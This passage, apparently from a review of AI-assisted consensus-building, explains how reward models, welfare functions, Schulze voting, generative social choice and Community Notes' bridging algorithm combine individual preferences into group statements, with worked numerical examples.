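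Newer prompted models may have caught up with trained reward models on some tasks. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), trained reward models' predictions had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised replies, roughly the same as those of the stronger prompted models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The trained models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and the human annotators agreed only moderately with one another. None of the comparisons described here includes a 2026 language model on consensus statements, so the advantage that training gave the Habermas Machine may no longer hold.

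### What the benchmarks reward

In Dong and colleagues' comparison of eight methods, the results depended heavily on who the users were. The three datasets contain, respectively, six simulated users designed to disagree, eight reward models acting as users, and five human annotators who compared summaries of Reddit posts. The method with a learned vector for each person did best, beating a separate model per person by up to 6%. When users strongly disagreed, the gap between the best and worst methods reached 36%. But nearly all the methods performed about equally well for the five human annotators, who agreed so often that a majority vote matched each of them at least 81% of the time.

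One of the eight reward models agreed with the majority vote only 33% of the time. The pooled model failed to predict that reward model's choices, a separate model succeeded, and the method with the best average only partly succeeded. This result should matter more than the 6% to anyone who wants to protect a group's least satisfied member.

Dong and colleagues also took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning and trained it further on one user's preferences at a time. Its accuracy on safety and reasoning benchmarks fell by up to 20% with the simulated users, but barely changed with the human annotators. A model that only ranks statements about speed limits doesn't need to check mathematics, but the loss would matter more if developers also trained the generator on the reward model's scores.

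On PRISM, a dataset with thousands of judgements from real people, pooled models, which ignore who made each judgement, predict choices surprisingly well. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan et al., 2025) reports 77.9% accuracy for a pooled model and between 52.8% and 74.3% for personalised ones. Ryan and colleagues also found that a pooled model beat every existing personalised method they tried, although their pooled model had more training data. This is probably because a model can learn a reply's general appeal from everyone's choices, but has only a couple of dozen choices per person from which to learn individual preferences. However, a pooled model can't distinguish between a group's members, so its accuracy doesn't help find a statement that the minority would also accept.

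In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove general appeal from the test. For each of 2,830 questions, a language model wrote one answer that met a list of the user's particular needs and one that deliberately avoided them. The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.9% in its best subject area, while the fine-tuned personalised models ranged from 49% to 68%.

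This is weak evidence about personalisation, because Ma and colleagues left the user's profile out of the input by default. Without it, a model could score above 50% only by picking the generally better answer. Human checkers rated the preferred answers as more helpful, by 4.97 to 4.30 out of 5 in the society and culture category. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote both answers in every pair, which may have helped it tell them apart.

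### Ranking accuracy and usefulness

Rezk and colleagues asked whether a reward model that ranks finished texts accurately is also good at guiding a language model as it writes. In reward-guided decoding, the system adds a reward score to the language model's score for each possible next token. The reward model must therefore score unfinished text, although it is usually trained on complete replies.

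They ranked the methods by how often the combined score favoured the reply a user preferred, then compared this ranking with the ranking by ordinary accuracy. On summaries of Reddit posts, Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.08 and 0.31. Ignoring ties, the more accurate of two reward models also ranked higher on the first measure only 54% to 66% of the time.

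Reward model accuracy was even less closely linked to the quality of the finished text. When the task was to write a paper's title in its author's style, reward models that differed by up to 20 points in accuracy led to titles that overlapped almost equally with the real ones. With the larger language models, putting similar examples of the author's earlier titles in the prompt worked better than any reward model.

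The DeepMind systems avoid the problem with unfinished text because best-of-N selection scores only complete statements. But ranking accuracy can be misleading there too. Sixteen drafts form 120 pairs, and only 15 of them include the draft a person likes most. A reward model that put that draft last but ordered the other 105 pairs perfectly would have an accuracy of 87.5%.

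## Combining individual predictions into a group score

Once a reward model has scored 16 candidate statements for each of five people, the system must use those 80 scores to choose one statement. Bakker and colleagues combine the five scores for each statement with a welfare function, a formula from economics that turns individual utilities into one figure for the group. The Habermas Machine converts each person's scores into a ranking and applies a voting rule to the rankings. Other researchers have designed procedures with proofs about how they treat minorities, but the proofs assume that the predictions are correct.

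### The welfare functions used in 2022

Bakker and colleagues take their welfare functions from a family with one parameter, α, which sets how heavily inequality counts against a statement. For members with utilities u₁ to uₙ, the group's welfare is

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

for any α of 0 or more except 1, where the geometric mean, (u₁ × … × uₙ)^(1/n), takes its place. They report that any welfare function satisfying six desirable axioms belongs to this family.

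Setting α to 0 gives the mean, which is the utilitarian rule. Setting it to 1 gives the Bernoulli–Nash rule, or Nash product, which maximises the product of the utilities. Under this rule, doubling any one member's utility improves the result equally, so moving one person from 1 to 2 counts as much as moving another from 3 to 6. As α grows, the lowest utilities matter more, and in the limit only the minimum counts. This is the egalitarian rule, which Bakker and colleagues connect with the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for making the worst-off member as well off as possible.

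The table applies the formula to two of the invented sets of ratings used earlier.

| α | Rated 7, 7, 7, 3, 3 | Rated 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 5.40 | 4.40 |
| 1 (Nash product) | 4.99 | 4.37 |
| 2 | 4.57 | 4.35 |
| 3 | 4.20 | 4.32 |
| No limit (egalitarian) | 3 | 4 |

The divisive statement scores highest until α reaches about 2.6. A third statement, rated 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1, would rank last at every α even though the largest share of people agree with it. No value of α makes the score a count of how many people agree, so getting that count requires a formula outside this family.

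While collecting training data, the researchers drew values of α at random from a log-normal distribution to choose which drafts participants would rate. They wanted to train the reward model on statements suited to many different rules.

### Why one person's scores may not compare with another's

For simplicity, Bakker and colleagues assume that preferences are "cardinal and comparable between participants". Cardinal means that the size of the gap between two scores is meaningful, as well as which score is higher. Comparable means that a score of 3 represents the same level of agreement for everyone. The way they trained the reward model does not guarantee that scores are comparable.

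The pairwise loss contains only differences of the form r(q, o, a) − r(q, o, b), in which both scores use the same person's opinion o. If we add to every score a number c(q, o) that may depend on the question and the opinion but not on the statement, it cancels in every difference. The old and new networks therefore have the same loss on every training pair, and the data provide no basis for choosing between them. This argument isn't in the 2022 paper, but it follows from the form of the loss.

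The effect on the group's choice depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose the model scores two statements, S and T, for three people:

| | S | T | Highest sum | Highest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 3, 3, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | S (7 to 6) | T (2 to 1) |
| Third person's scores raised by 5 | 3, 3, 6 | 2, 2, 7 | S (12 to 11) | S (3 to 2) |

The third person prefers T by one point in both rows. The utilitarian rule picks S both times, because adding a constant to one person's scores changes every statement's total by the same amount. The egalitarian rule switches from T to S because the third person's high scores in the second row count as strong satisfaction with every statement, so that person's preference no longer affects the result.

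The Nash product is even more fragile. With the original scores, S has a product of 9 and T a product of 8. Subtracting half a point from everybody's scores makes T win, by about 3.4 to 3.1. Reward-model scores can also be negative, in which case the formula may give a meaningless answer or none, so a developer has to convert them to positive numbers first. An obvious conversion is exp(r), the Bradley–Terry strength, but it makes the Nash rule choose the same option as the utilitarian rule applied to the raw scores, because the product of the strengths is the exponential of the summed scores.

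Adding a constant to all of one person's scores doesn't change the utilitarian rule's ranking, but the rule still assumes that a one-point gap means the same for everyone, which may not be true. A gap in Bradley–Terry scores reflects how confident the model is about a person's choice, with 1.1 points corresponding to a 75% chance and 2.9 to a 95% chance. Someone whose opinion makes their choice easy to predict may therefore influence the sum more than someone who cares just as much but wrote something vaguer.

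In practice, the scores may well be roughly comparable across people, because one network with one final layer produces all of them and training doesn't reward large offsets for particular opinions. But the loss doesn't guarantee this, and pairwise accuracy can't detect a mismatch, since adding a constant to one person's scores leaves that person's predicted choices unchanged.

Detecting arbitrary offsets between people's predicted scores requires their actual ratings. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, surveyed 100 US residents about abortion policy and asked each to rate how well five statements captured their view, from 0 to 6. The researchers then gave GPT-4o a participant's written answers and ratings of four statements, and had it predict the rating of the fifth. The average error was 0.93 of a point. To test comparisons across people, they took pairs of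 predictions with different true ratings and checked whether the predictions were in the right order. The order was right in 86.7% of all pairs, and in 83.3% of the pairs in which two different people had rated the same statement. Arbitrary offsets between people would have lowered the second figure.

GPT-4o had an advantage over the DeepMind reward models because it used four of a person's earlier ratings, which are better evidence of how generously that person rates than their opinion on a topic such as speed limits. Testing predictions cannot establish that two people who both choose "excellently" are equally satisfied.

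### Why changing the rule made no difference in 2022

Bakker and colleagues tested in a separate experiment whether the choice of welfare function mattered to real groups. Their main system selected statements using the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian functions, and participants rated those statements. The researchers then used the actual ratings to calculate each group's welfare under all three functions. If the functions worked as intended, the egalitarian choice should have had the highest minimum rating, the utilitarian choice the highest mean, and the Nash choice the highest Nash welfare.

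None of the three showed the expected advantage. The confidence interval excluded chance in only one of the nine comparisons, and in that one the utilitarian choices had higher egalitarian welfare than the egalitarian choices, the opposite of what was expected. With nine comparisons, one such result could easily be luck.

Their explanation is that the utilitarian rule already helps the least satisfied member. In the main experiments, utilitarian selection raised the minimum rating as well as the mean, so the three rules would often select similar statements. This is plausible for groups of four or five choosing among drafts from a single generator, especially since about half of the groups had no dissenter to begin with.

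Another possible explanation is that people's scores may not have been comparable. If some people's scores carried an arbitrary offset, the egalitarian rule would tend to protect whoever had the lowest offset instead of whoever disliked the statement most. The utilitarian rule would be unaffected and could then produce the better minimum, as it did in the one clear comparison. Ordinary prediction error might have the same effect, because a minimum depends on a single prediction, which may be the lowest only because it is wrong, while a mean averages out some of the errors in all five predictions.

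The published result can't distinguish between these explanations, but the experiment's data probably could. One check is how often the three rules select the same draft from a batch of 16. If they nearly always do, the paper's explanation is enough. Another check is whether people with higher average predicted scores also gave higher average ratings. If the two averages are unrelated, the offsets are arbitrary and the experiment wasn't a fair test of the egalitarian rule.

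### The ranked vote in the Habermas Machine

Tessler and colleagues simulate an election, using the members' predicted rankings as ballots, instead of adding up scores. The same voting rule picks the real winner when the participants later rank a set of statements themselves. The *Science* article describes the rule by one of its properties, independence of clones. Fish and colleagues identify it as Schulze's voting rule.

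The Schulze method starts from head-to-head contests. Suppose nine people rank three statements:

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | S, then T, then U |
| 3 | T, then U, then S |
| 2 | U, then S, then T |

S beats T by 6 to 3, T beats U by 7 to 2, and U beats S by 5 to 4. Each statement loses to one of the others, so majority rule alone can't pick a winner.

The method therefore also counts indirect victories. S loses to U directly, but S beats T and T beats U, which forms a chain from S to U. A chain's strength is the smallest number of votes received by the winner of any contest in it. The winners here received 6 and 7 votes, so the chain has a strength of 6. The only chain from U to S is U's direct win, which has a strength of 5, so S ranks above U.

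The same comparison puts S above T, because the direct link from S to T has 6 votes, while the chain from T through U to S has a strength of only 5. T ranks above U by 7 to 5. S therefore wins the election, and the method overrides only the closest result, U's 5–4 victory over S. If one statement beats every other head to head, that statement wins.

### Near-duplicate statements

A language model that writes 16 drafts from the same five opinions will often write several that are nearly identical. Many voting rules handle near-duplicates badly. If the nine people above voted only for their favourite, S would win with four votes against three for T and two for U. But if the choices also included S′, a lightly reworded copy of S, and two of S's four supporters preferred it, S and S′ would get two votes each and T would win with three.

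The opposite can happen under the Borda count, the rule that pooled reward-model training approximates. On the original ballots, S and T tie with 10 points each. If we add T′, a slightly worse copy that everybody ranks immediately below T, T rises to 19 points and S to 16. Every ballot gives T an extra point for ranking above T′, but S gains a point only from the ballots that rank S above T.

Independence of clones rules out both effects. Clones are candidates that every voter ranks next to one another. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) defines independence of clones as the requirement that replacing a candidate with a set of clones neither help nor harm that candidate or any other. The Schulze method still elects either S or S′ when both are on the ballot, however the nine people order the two.

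The guarantee doesn't strictly apply to predicted rankings. Two drafts that differ by a single clause aren't clones if one member cares a great deal about that clause. Even when every real person would rank two drafts side by side, small errors in the reward model's scores can put a third draft between them. The guarantee should still remove most of the advantage or disadvantage a draft gets from having a near-duplicate.

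### What a ranking leaves out

Adding 5 to all of one person's scores doesn't change that person's ranking, and neither does multiplying them by a positive number. Freedman (2026) makes the point about multiplication in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, for juries of reward models that vote in a similar way. Because the Habermas Machine combines rankings, it avoids the problem of comparing scores between people.

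The Schulze method ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. In the earlier group where three members slightly preferred A and two strongly preferred B, it returns A, just as the pooled reward model did, while both the utilitarian and the egalitarian rule return B. Tessler and colleagues call their election fair because each participant's vote has equal weight, but even with equal votes, a bare majority can outvote everyone else on every question. Any protection the Habermas Machine gives a minority therefore has to come from the drafts and the round of critiques.

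People also can't reject every option in a ranking, so the winner may be merely the least bad. Before the vote, a developer could screen out drafts that anyone is likely to reject, but that would need a reward model trained on ratings.

### Guarantees for a set of statements

Fish and colleagues use a procedure that returns a slate of k statements rather than one statement for everyone. Each statement is meant to express the full viewpoint of an equal share of the population. This makes it possible to state what fair treatment of a minority requires.

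They call their requirement balanced justified representation. Each person is matched to one statement on the slate, so that every statement has the same number of people, give or take one. With 100 people and five statements, each statement has 20 people. The slate then fails if there is a group of at least 20 people, a possible statement (whether or not anyone has written it), and a rating level such that everyone in the group would rate that statement at or above the level but rates their matched statement below it. This prevents a slate from entirely leaving out a group that is large enough to deserve a statement and united enough to share one.

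The procedure that meets this requirement builds the slate one statement at a time:

- Find the statement that makes the 20th most satisfied person as satisfied as possible, among all the people still unmatched.
- Add it to the slate and match it to the 20 people who like it most.
- Set those 20 people aside and repeat with the rest.

This requires predicting any person's rating of any statement, which is the reward model's task, and writing the best possible statement for the purpose. If both are done perfectly, the slate always satisfies the requirement.

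The writing step also can't be made arbitrarily small. Fish and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee representation if the generator can read the opinions of even slightly fewer people at once than one statement has to represent. Even when it can read up to an eighth of the population at once, the number of requests needed can grow exponentially with the population. These results rely on contrived preferences, in which almost any set of people has some statement that only they like. If the complexity of preferences is bounded, random samples are enough, and the sample size needed doesn't depend on the size of the population.

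GPT-4o was good at writing a statement for a given set of people but bad at finding a set of people who could share one, so the researchers used clustering for that part. They then tested a slate of five statements on abortion with a fresh sample of 100 US residents. Of these, 84 said that the statement they were matched with captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a level below "well". *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) described the approach as the only one so far with verifiable guarantees of representation. In a sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) developed the guarantees further and built a system called the Proportional Slate Engine.

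For a single consensus statement (k = 1), though, the guarantee rules out very little. The only group large enough to object is the whole population, and it can object only if some other statement would please its least satisfied reader more than the chosen one pleases its most satisfied reader. Statement A, with ratings of 7, 7, 7, 1 and 1, easily meets this standard. The procedure does better than the guarantee requires, because when k is 1 it searches for the statement with the highest minimum rating, which is the egalitarian rule. Like that rule, it needs ratings that are comparable across people.

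### A fair lottery over statements

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* applies fairness to the writing process. The researchers object that the Habermas Machine's vote comes too late, because a fair choice among drafts can't correct a bias in how the model wrote them. They treat writing as a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of step-by-step choice. Each step adds one token, so the possible texts form a tree that branches at every token. A prompted language model again stands in for each member, and the member's utility for a finished statement is the probability that that model would have written it.

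The guarantee applies to a lottery, which gives each statement a probability of being returned. A coalition with two fifths of the members, for example, has a claim to two fifths of the probability. It can block the lottery if assigning that share to other statements would leave all its members at least as well off as the full lottery does, and at least one of them better off. A lottery that no coalition can block is in the *ex-ante core*, where "ex ante" means before the draw.

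Suppose three of five members have a utility of 1 for statement A and 0 for B, and the other two have the reverse. Always returning A gives the other two a utility of 0. They could get 0.4 each by putting their two fifths of the probability on B, so they block it. Maximising Nash welfare, the product of everyone's expected utilities, means maximising p³(1 − p)², where p is the probability of returning A, which gives p = 0.6. The three supporters of A then expect 0.6 and the other two expect 0.4, which is what each side could obtain alone, and nobody can block this outcome.

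The same rule also chooses a compromise if there is a good enough one. If we add a statement worth 0.7 to all five people, the lottery with the highest Nash welfare chooses it every time. This happens only if the compromise is worth at least 0.6 to each person.

A lottery that maximises Nash welfare always lies in the core, and computers can reliably solve this kind of optimisation problem. The difficulty is that there are so many possible texts, about 10¹⁵ with just two options for each of 50 tokens. The researchers therefore suggest building statements from larger chunks and considering only the texts this allows, though the guarantee then covers only those texts. They prove that there is no limit to how much this restriction can lower Nash welfare, because the omitted texts may be the ones everybody likes.

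In a small simulation with 81 possible texts and randomly generated preferences, no coalition could block the Nash lottery. As preferences became more polarised, coalitions could gain more by blocking the utilitarian choice.

A group that wants to publish a common position may find a lottery hard to accept. In the example without a compromise, the lottery has a 40% chance of choosing B, which three of the five members value at zero. B would not be a consensus statement, even though the lottery was fair to those three members beforehand.

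### Searching for the best worst case

To produce a single statement, the researchers drop the lottery and search the tree for the text with the highest egalitarian welfare, which is its total log-probability under the model of the member who likes it least. The tree is far too large to search completely, so they tried two shortcuts. Finite lookahead examines all continuations of up to four tokens, with two options for each token, then adds the first token of the best one to the text and repeats. Beam search keeps the four most promising unfinished texts at every step.

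When no next word suits everyone, a system that scores one token at a time tends to pick something noncommittal. Looking ahead is meant to prevent this hedging, because the system can write a contentious phrase if it finds that a suitable qualification can follow.

The test used three questions and the participants' real opinions from the Habermas Machine data. A prompted Llama model with eight billion parameters simulated every participant. The researchers scored each statement by its perplexity for the worst-off simulated participant, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 3 means that the model was, on average, as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among three equally likely ones.

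| Method | Average worst-case perplexity |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Finite lookahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure with prompted models | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statements | 15.69 |

These figures show that the search finds statements that score well on the measure it optimises, but not that people would prefer those statements, because the participants were simulated and the same Llama model both guided the search and scored the results. The comparison particularly disadvantages the original Habermas Machine because Chinchilla wrote its statements and, as the researchers acknowledge, a Llama model would assign lower probability to another model's phrasing regardless of content. Best-of-N selection also chose from only four drafts, whereas Bakker and colleagues used 16.

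Probabilities have one advantage over Bradley–Terry scores. Each simulated person's probabilities for all possible texts must add up to 1, so no arbitrary constant can be added to anyone's scores. But a model prompted with a vague opinion will probably spread its probability over more texts and so assign less to each. The person holding that opinion would look dissatisfied with everything, and an egalitarian search would then mainly favor texts that suit them.

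The researchers prove nothing about whether the single statements are fair. They recommend treating these statements as material for further discussion rather than as binding decisions.

### When the rule changes the winner

Freedman's experiment suggests that the importance of the aggregation rule depends on the group, so the 2022 null result may not hold for every group. She simulated jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, giving each juror individual weights on six moral values such as care, equality, loyalty and purity. A reward model fitted to each juror's comparisons then ranked possible answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Juries of 30 voted under four rules: plurality (most first places), Borda, instant runoff (which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places) and Copeland (most head-to-head victories).

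When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules picked the same answer in seven cases out of nine. When juries were drawn equally from all three centuries, the rules agreed on one question out of three. On the other two questions, gender equality and marriage, plurality and instant runoff chose the sixteenth-century jury's favourite, while Borda and Copeland chose the twentieth-century jury's. The rules based mainly on first places seem to have favoured the most united bloc, while those that use whole rankings chose the middle answer.

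Whether the rules agree presumably depends more on how the jurors disagree than on how much. The twentieth-century jurors' rankings had almost no correlation with one another (about 0.08), yet all four rules agreed on every question. The twenty-first-century jurors' rankings were much more similar, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.50, but the only two single-century cases in which the rules split were theirs. The experiment used three questions and jurors whose values Freedman wrote by hand, so it shows that the rule can decide the outcome, but it doesn't show how often it would for real groups.

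Freedman prefers instant runoff because it is independent of clones. This property is useful here, as in the Habermas Machine, because language models tend to produce clusters of similar texts. Unlike the Schulze method, instant runoff can fail to elect a statement that beats every other head to head. She did not include the Schulze method or any rule that uses the size of the scores.

### When nobody specifies a rule

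A developer can also skip the reward model and the formula and ask a language model for a fair group choice. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested this with tasks that each gave two users' ratings of five options and asked for one recommendation. In the main set of tasks, the option with the highest sum differed from the option with the highest minimum. In one of these tasks, the first user gave option C a 1 and option D a 4, while the second gave C a 9 and D a 4. C has the higher sum (10 to 8), and D has the higher minimum (4 to 1).

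Du gave three models 600 tasks of this kind with invented ratings and 600 with real film ratings. When the prompt didn't specify who should decide how to balance the users' preferences, the models picked an option in 93% to 98% of cases. When the users told the models to leave that decision to them, the models picked an option in one of 3,600 responses, and nearly always explained the alternatives and asked which approach the users wanted. When the users told the models to choose an approach themselves, the models always picked an option.

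The models' choices varied a great deal. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the highest sum. Almost all the other choices matched the highest minimum.

| Model | Invented ratings, no instruction | Invented ratings, model told to choose | Film ratings, no instruction | Film ratings, model told to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 58.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9 | 52.8 | 26.9 | 40.5 |
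| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2 | 81.0 | 60.9 | 86.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears to strongly favor the utilitarian choice on invented ratings but splits almost evenly on films. When Du repeated a prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol changed its choice in 8% of cases, Qwen in 10% and Claude in 20%. Yet all three could apply either rule on request, with 1,500 correct answers out of 1,500.

Du tested two users with numerical ratings, which is very different from five people with written opinions, and did not test consensus statements. But a prompt that asks for "a statement everyone can accept" also leaves the model to decide how to combine people's preferences, and swapping one model for another could change whose preferences prevail without anyone noticing. With an explicit formula or vote, participants can at least see the rule and argue about it.

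Naming the rule in the prompt may not be enough when the model also has to write the text. Du's models were given the ratings and only had to do arithmetic. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write a statement that would satisfy a specified number of people as well as possible, the statement depended too little on that number.

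## Learning agreement across groups directly from rating patterns

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, looks for agreement in people's ratings rather than in written opinions. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. It decides this using a bridging score, whose core calculation uses the ratings but not the wording of the note.

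Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the algorithm when the company was still Twitter and called the feature Birdwatch.

### How a note gets its score

Count a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

r(u, n) = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The general mean μ reflects how readily raters call notes helpful, and the rater term i_u reflects how lenient a particular rater is. The viewpoint factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on the same scale. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note term i_n, which is the bridging score, captures the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain.

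The algorithm works from ratings alone, without data on the raters' politics. It starts with a table of ratings in which most cells are empty and looks for the numbers that best reproduce the filled cells, a technique called matrix factorization. People who tend to rate the same notes alike end up with similar viewpoint factors. According to *Community Notes by X*, the resulting scale roughly matches left and right in US politics.

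Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Eighty are in camp 1, with a viewpoint of 1, and twenty are in camp 2, with a viewpoint of −1. The general mean is 0.2, and every rater term is set to zero for simplicity.

| Note | Helpful, camp 1 | Helpful, camp 2 | Helpful, everyone | Note's viewpoint | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0 | 0.45 |

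Note A's numbers add up to its ratings in both camps, with 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.90 in camp 1 and 0.2 + 0.35 − 0.35 = 0.20 in camp 2. A does better than B in a simple count because camp 1 is so large, but B has the higher note term because the model attributes A's extra support in camp 1 to viewpoint. If camp 1 had 800 raters instead of 80, A's overall share would rise to 88% but its note term would stay at 0.35.

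In the 2022 version, Twitter displayed a note if its term was at least 0.40 and labelled it "not helpful" if the term was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between needed more ratings. Under these thresholds, Twitter would display B but not A.

The table leaves out the training penalties on large values, which matter most when only one camp has rated a note, because a high note term and a strong viewpoint would then explain the approval equally well. Wojcik and colleagues penalized the general mean, rater terms and note terms five times as heavily as viewpoints (0.15 against 0.03), so the model attributes approval to viewpoint where possible. If all the raters have a viewpoint of 1 and their own terms are held fixed, the penalty is lowest when viewpoint explains five sixths of the extra approval and the note term explains one sixth. Unanimous approval from camp 1 is 0.8 above the general mean, so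 the note term would be at most about 0.13, which is too low for the note to be displayed however many more raters from that camp approve it.

The note term depends on where zero falls on the viewpoint scale, because it is the rating the model predicts for someone with a viewpoint of zero, minus the general mean. The example put the two camps at equal distances from zero. If camp 1 had a viewpoint of 0.5 instead of 1, the same ratings would give A a note term of about 0.47, raising it above B's. The fit determines these positions, so the formula doesn't guarantee that two camps of different sizes count equally.

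### Sparse ratings and filtered raters

The algorithm can work with few ratings. After removing notes with fewer than five ratings and people who had rated fewer than ten notes, Wojcik and colleagues had 124,241 ratings of 7,088 notes by 3,261 people. That is about half a percent of the possible pairs of person and note, and the median note had ten ratings. With so little data, they represented each viewpoint with a single number. A second number would have reduced the error on held-out ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073.

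The model was fitted twice. The first fit gave each note a provisional label, and raters then had to match those labels in at least 66% of their early ratings that counted. Raters who had written notes also had to meet a standard for their own notes. These filters removed roughly half the raters and half the ratings before the second fit. They should keep out careless and malicious raters, but they will also remove some sincere dissenters. The score is meant to show how widely people accept a note, so excluding people who often disagreed with other raters partly shapes the result it is supposed to measure.

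In an April 2022 survey of Twitter users, 64% of respondents found the selected notes helpful, and people who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post. An earlier survey compared the algorithm with baselines, including a rule that required 84% of raters to call a note helpful. The algorithm's notes scored higher on perceived helpfulness by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. However, the researchers also used that earlier survey to choose the algorithm, which tends to exaggerate its advantage, and the April survey did not compare it with the baselines.

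The raters' judgments of whether a note provided useful context are also weaker evidence of endorsement than the agreement ratings that Bakker and colleagues collected.

### Changes to the rules since 2022

The basic equation was still in use in 2025, but the 0.40 threshold was no longer the only test. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a March 2025 change to the project's public documentation, describes several models that share the same logic and settings but run on different parts of the data. One covers countries where the feature is well established, another covers places where it launched recently, and others cover particular topics. The topic models skip the filter on raters because it would leave too little data.

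A note also faces a higher threshold if many more raters mark it "incorrect" than the model predicts. A rule added in February 2025 directly uses the note's average helpfulness on each side of the viewpoint scale. It marks a note "not helpful" if both averages are 0.4 or less and their mean is 0.3 or less, provided that at least three people on each side have rated it.

X also uses a supervised model to identify notes that are likely to lose their helpful status. The model can delay a note by up to 180 minutes, but according to Community Notes, the final status always comes from matrix factorization.

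In November 2025, X announced a pilot of a new way to aggregate ratings, according to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Community Notes has also shown a random test group notes selected by an experimental "Gaussian Model". Meta initially built its own version of Community Notes on X's open-source algorithm, according to its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025).

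### Training a language model on a bridging score

Matrix factorization can't score a note that nobody has rated. To choose between new drafts, a developer needs a reward model that predicts the bridging score from the text. The most direct way is to take the note terms as labels and train by least squares:

loss = (R(post, note) − i_n)²

R is the reward model's output. The disadvantage is that each note's ratings become a single label, so the 124,241 ratings in the 2022 data would be reduced to 7,088 training examples, about half of them based on ten ratings or fewer.

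In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose a different method, reinforcement learning from community feedback. Their reward model would learn from past ratings to predict how various types of users would rate a new note. The system would then calculate the note term from these simulated ratings, and reinforcement learning would train the language model to write notes with higher predicted terms.

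The reward is collective, but this reward model predicts individual reactions, much as the DeepMind models do, so every rating can be a training example. The bridging calculation replaces a welfare function or an election. This works only if the predicted ratings are right for each type of user. If the model misjudges how one group will react, the bridging calculation will score a divisive note as a unifying one.

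The proposal includes a research agenda but no experimental results, so it is unknown how well such a reward model would work. Li and colleagues expect that maximising the predicted score alone would produce safe, bland notes, and they suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or framing. They would let language models write notes but leave all the rating to people, so a wrong prediction would waste raters' time more often than it would lead to a bad note being published.

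X has since adopted that division of labour. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counts 27 AI accounts enrolled to write notes, which people rate in the same way as everyone else's. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) describes a later feature, Collaborative Notes, in which contributors rate an AI draft and suggest changes, and the system decides whether a new version is a meaningful improvement. A language model can take part in either scheme without being trained on bridging scores.

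Past ratings can also guide best-of-N selection, which leaves the language model that writes the drafts unchanged. In Supernotes, a 2024 system, a language model combines the notes people have already proposed for a post into new candidates. A scoring model trained on past Community Notes ratings then picks the candidate that people with different viewpoints seem most likely to find helpful. This suits posts where several notes contain useful information but none has won enough support to appear. Like the Habermas Machine, Supernotes builds on participants' own contributions, but these are competing corrections rather than opinions on a policy.

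*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the name "reinforcement learning from community feedback" for training on pairwise preferences between papers, derived from citations. Citations measure a community's behaviour but not necessarily agreement across its groups, because a paper can collect plenty of them from one large school of thought while everyone else ignores it. To make citations a bridging signal, the researchers would have to check whether they came from scientists who usually cite different work from one another.

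### Polis and support in every group

The consultation platform Polis (also written Pol.is) groups participants by their votes on one another's statements. It fills in missing votes, places participants on a two-dimensional map and sorts them into clusters of people who vote alike. It then ranks the statements by their support across the clusters.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula. For each group, Polis estimates the probability that a random member agrees with the statement:

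(number who agree + 1) / (number of votes + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 pull the estimate toward 1/2 when there are few votes. A group that hasn't voted gets exactly 1/2. If every voter in a group disagrees, the estimate is 1/5 with three votes and about 1/100 with a hundred. The score is the product of all the groups' estimates.

The two notes in the earlier table can be treated as Polis statements. Group 1 contains 80% of the participants, and 90% of them support A, compared with 20% of group 2. B has 65% support in both groups. If the groups are large enough that the added votes barely change the result, A scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and B scores 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42. B therefore ranks well above A, although more people support A overall.

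Multiplying lets even a small group give a statement a low score by opposing it together, which The Computational Democracy Project intends as a protection against the tyranny of the majority. Remesh, the other consultation platform, typically uses groups specified in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians in a peacebuilding project. It applies the egalitarian rule to these groups instead of to individuals, taking the lowest approval rate among them.

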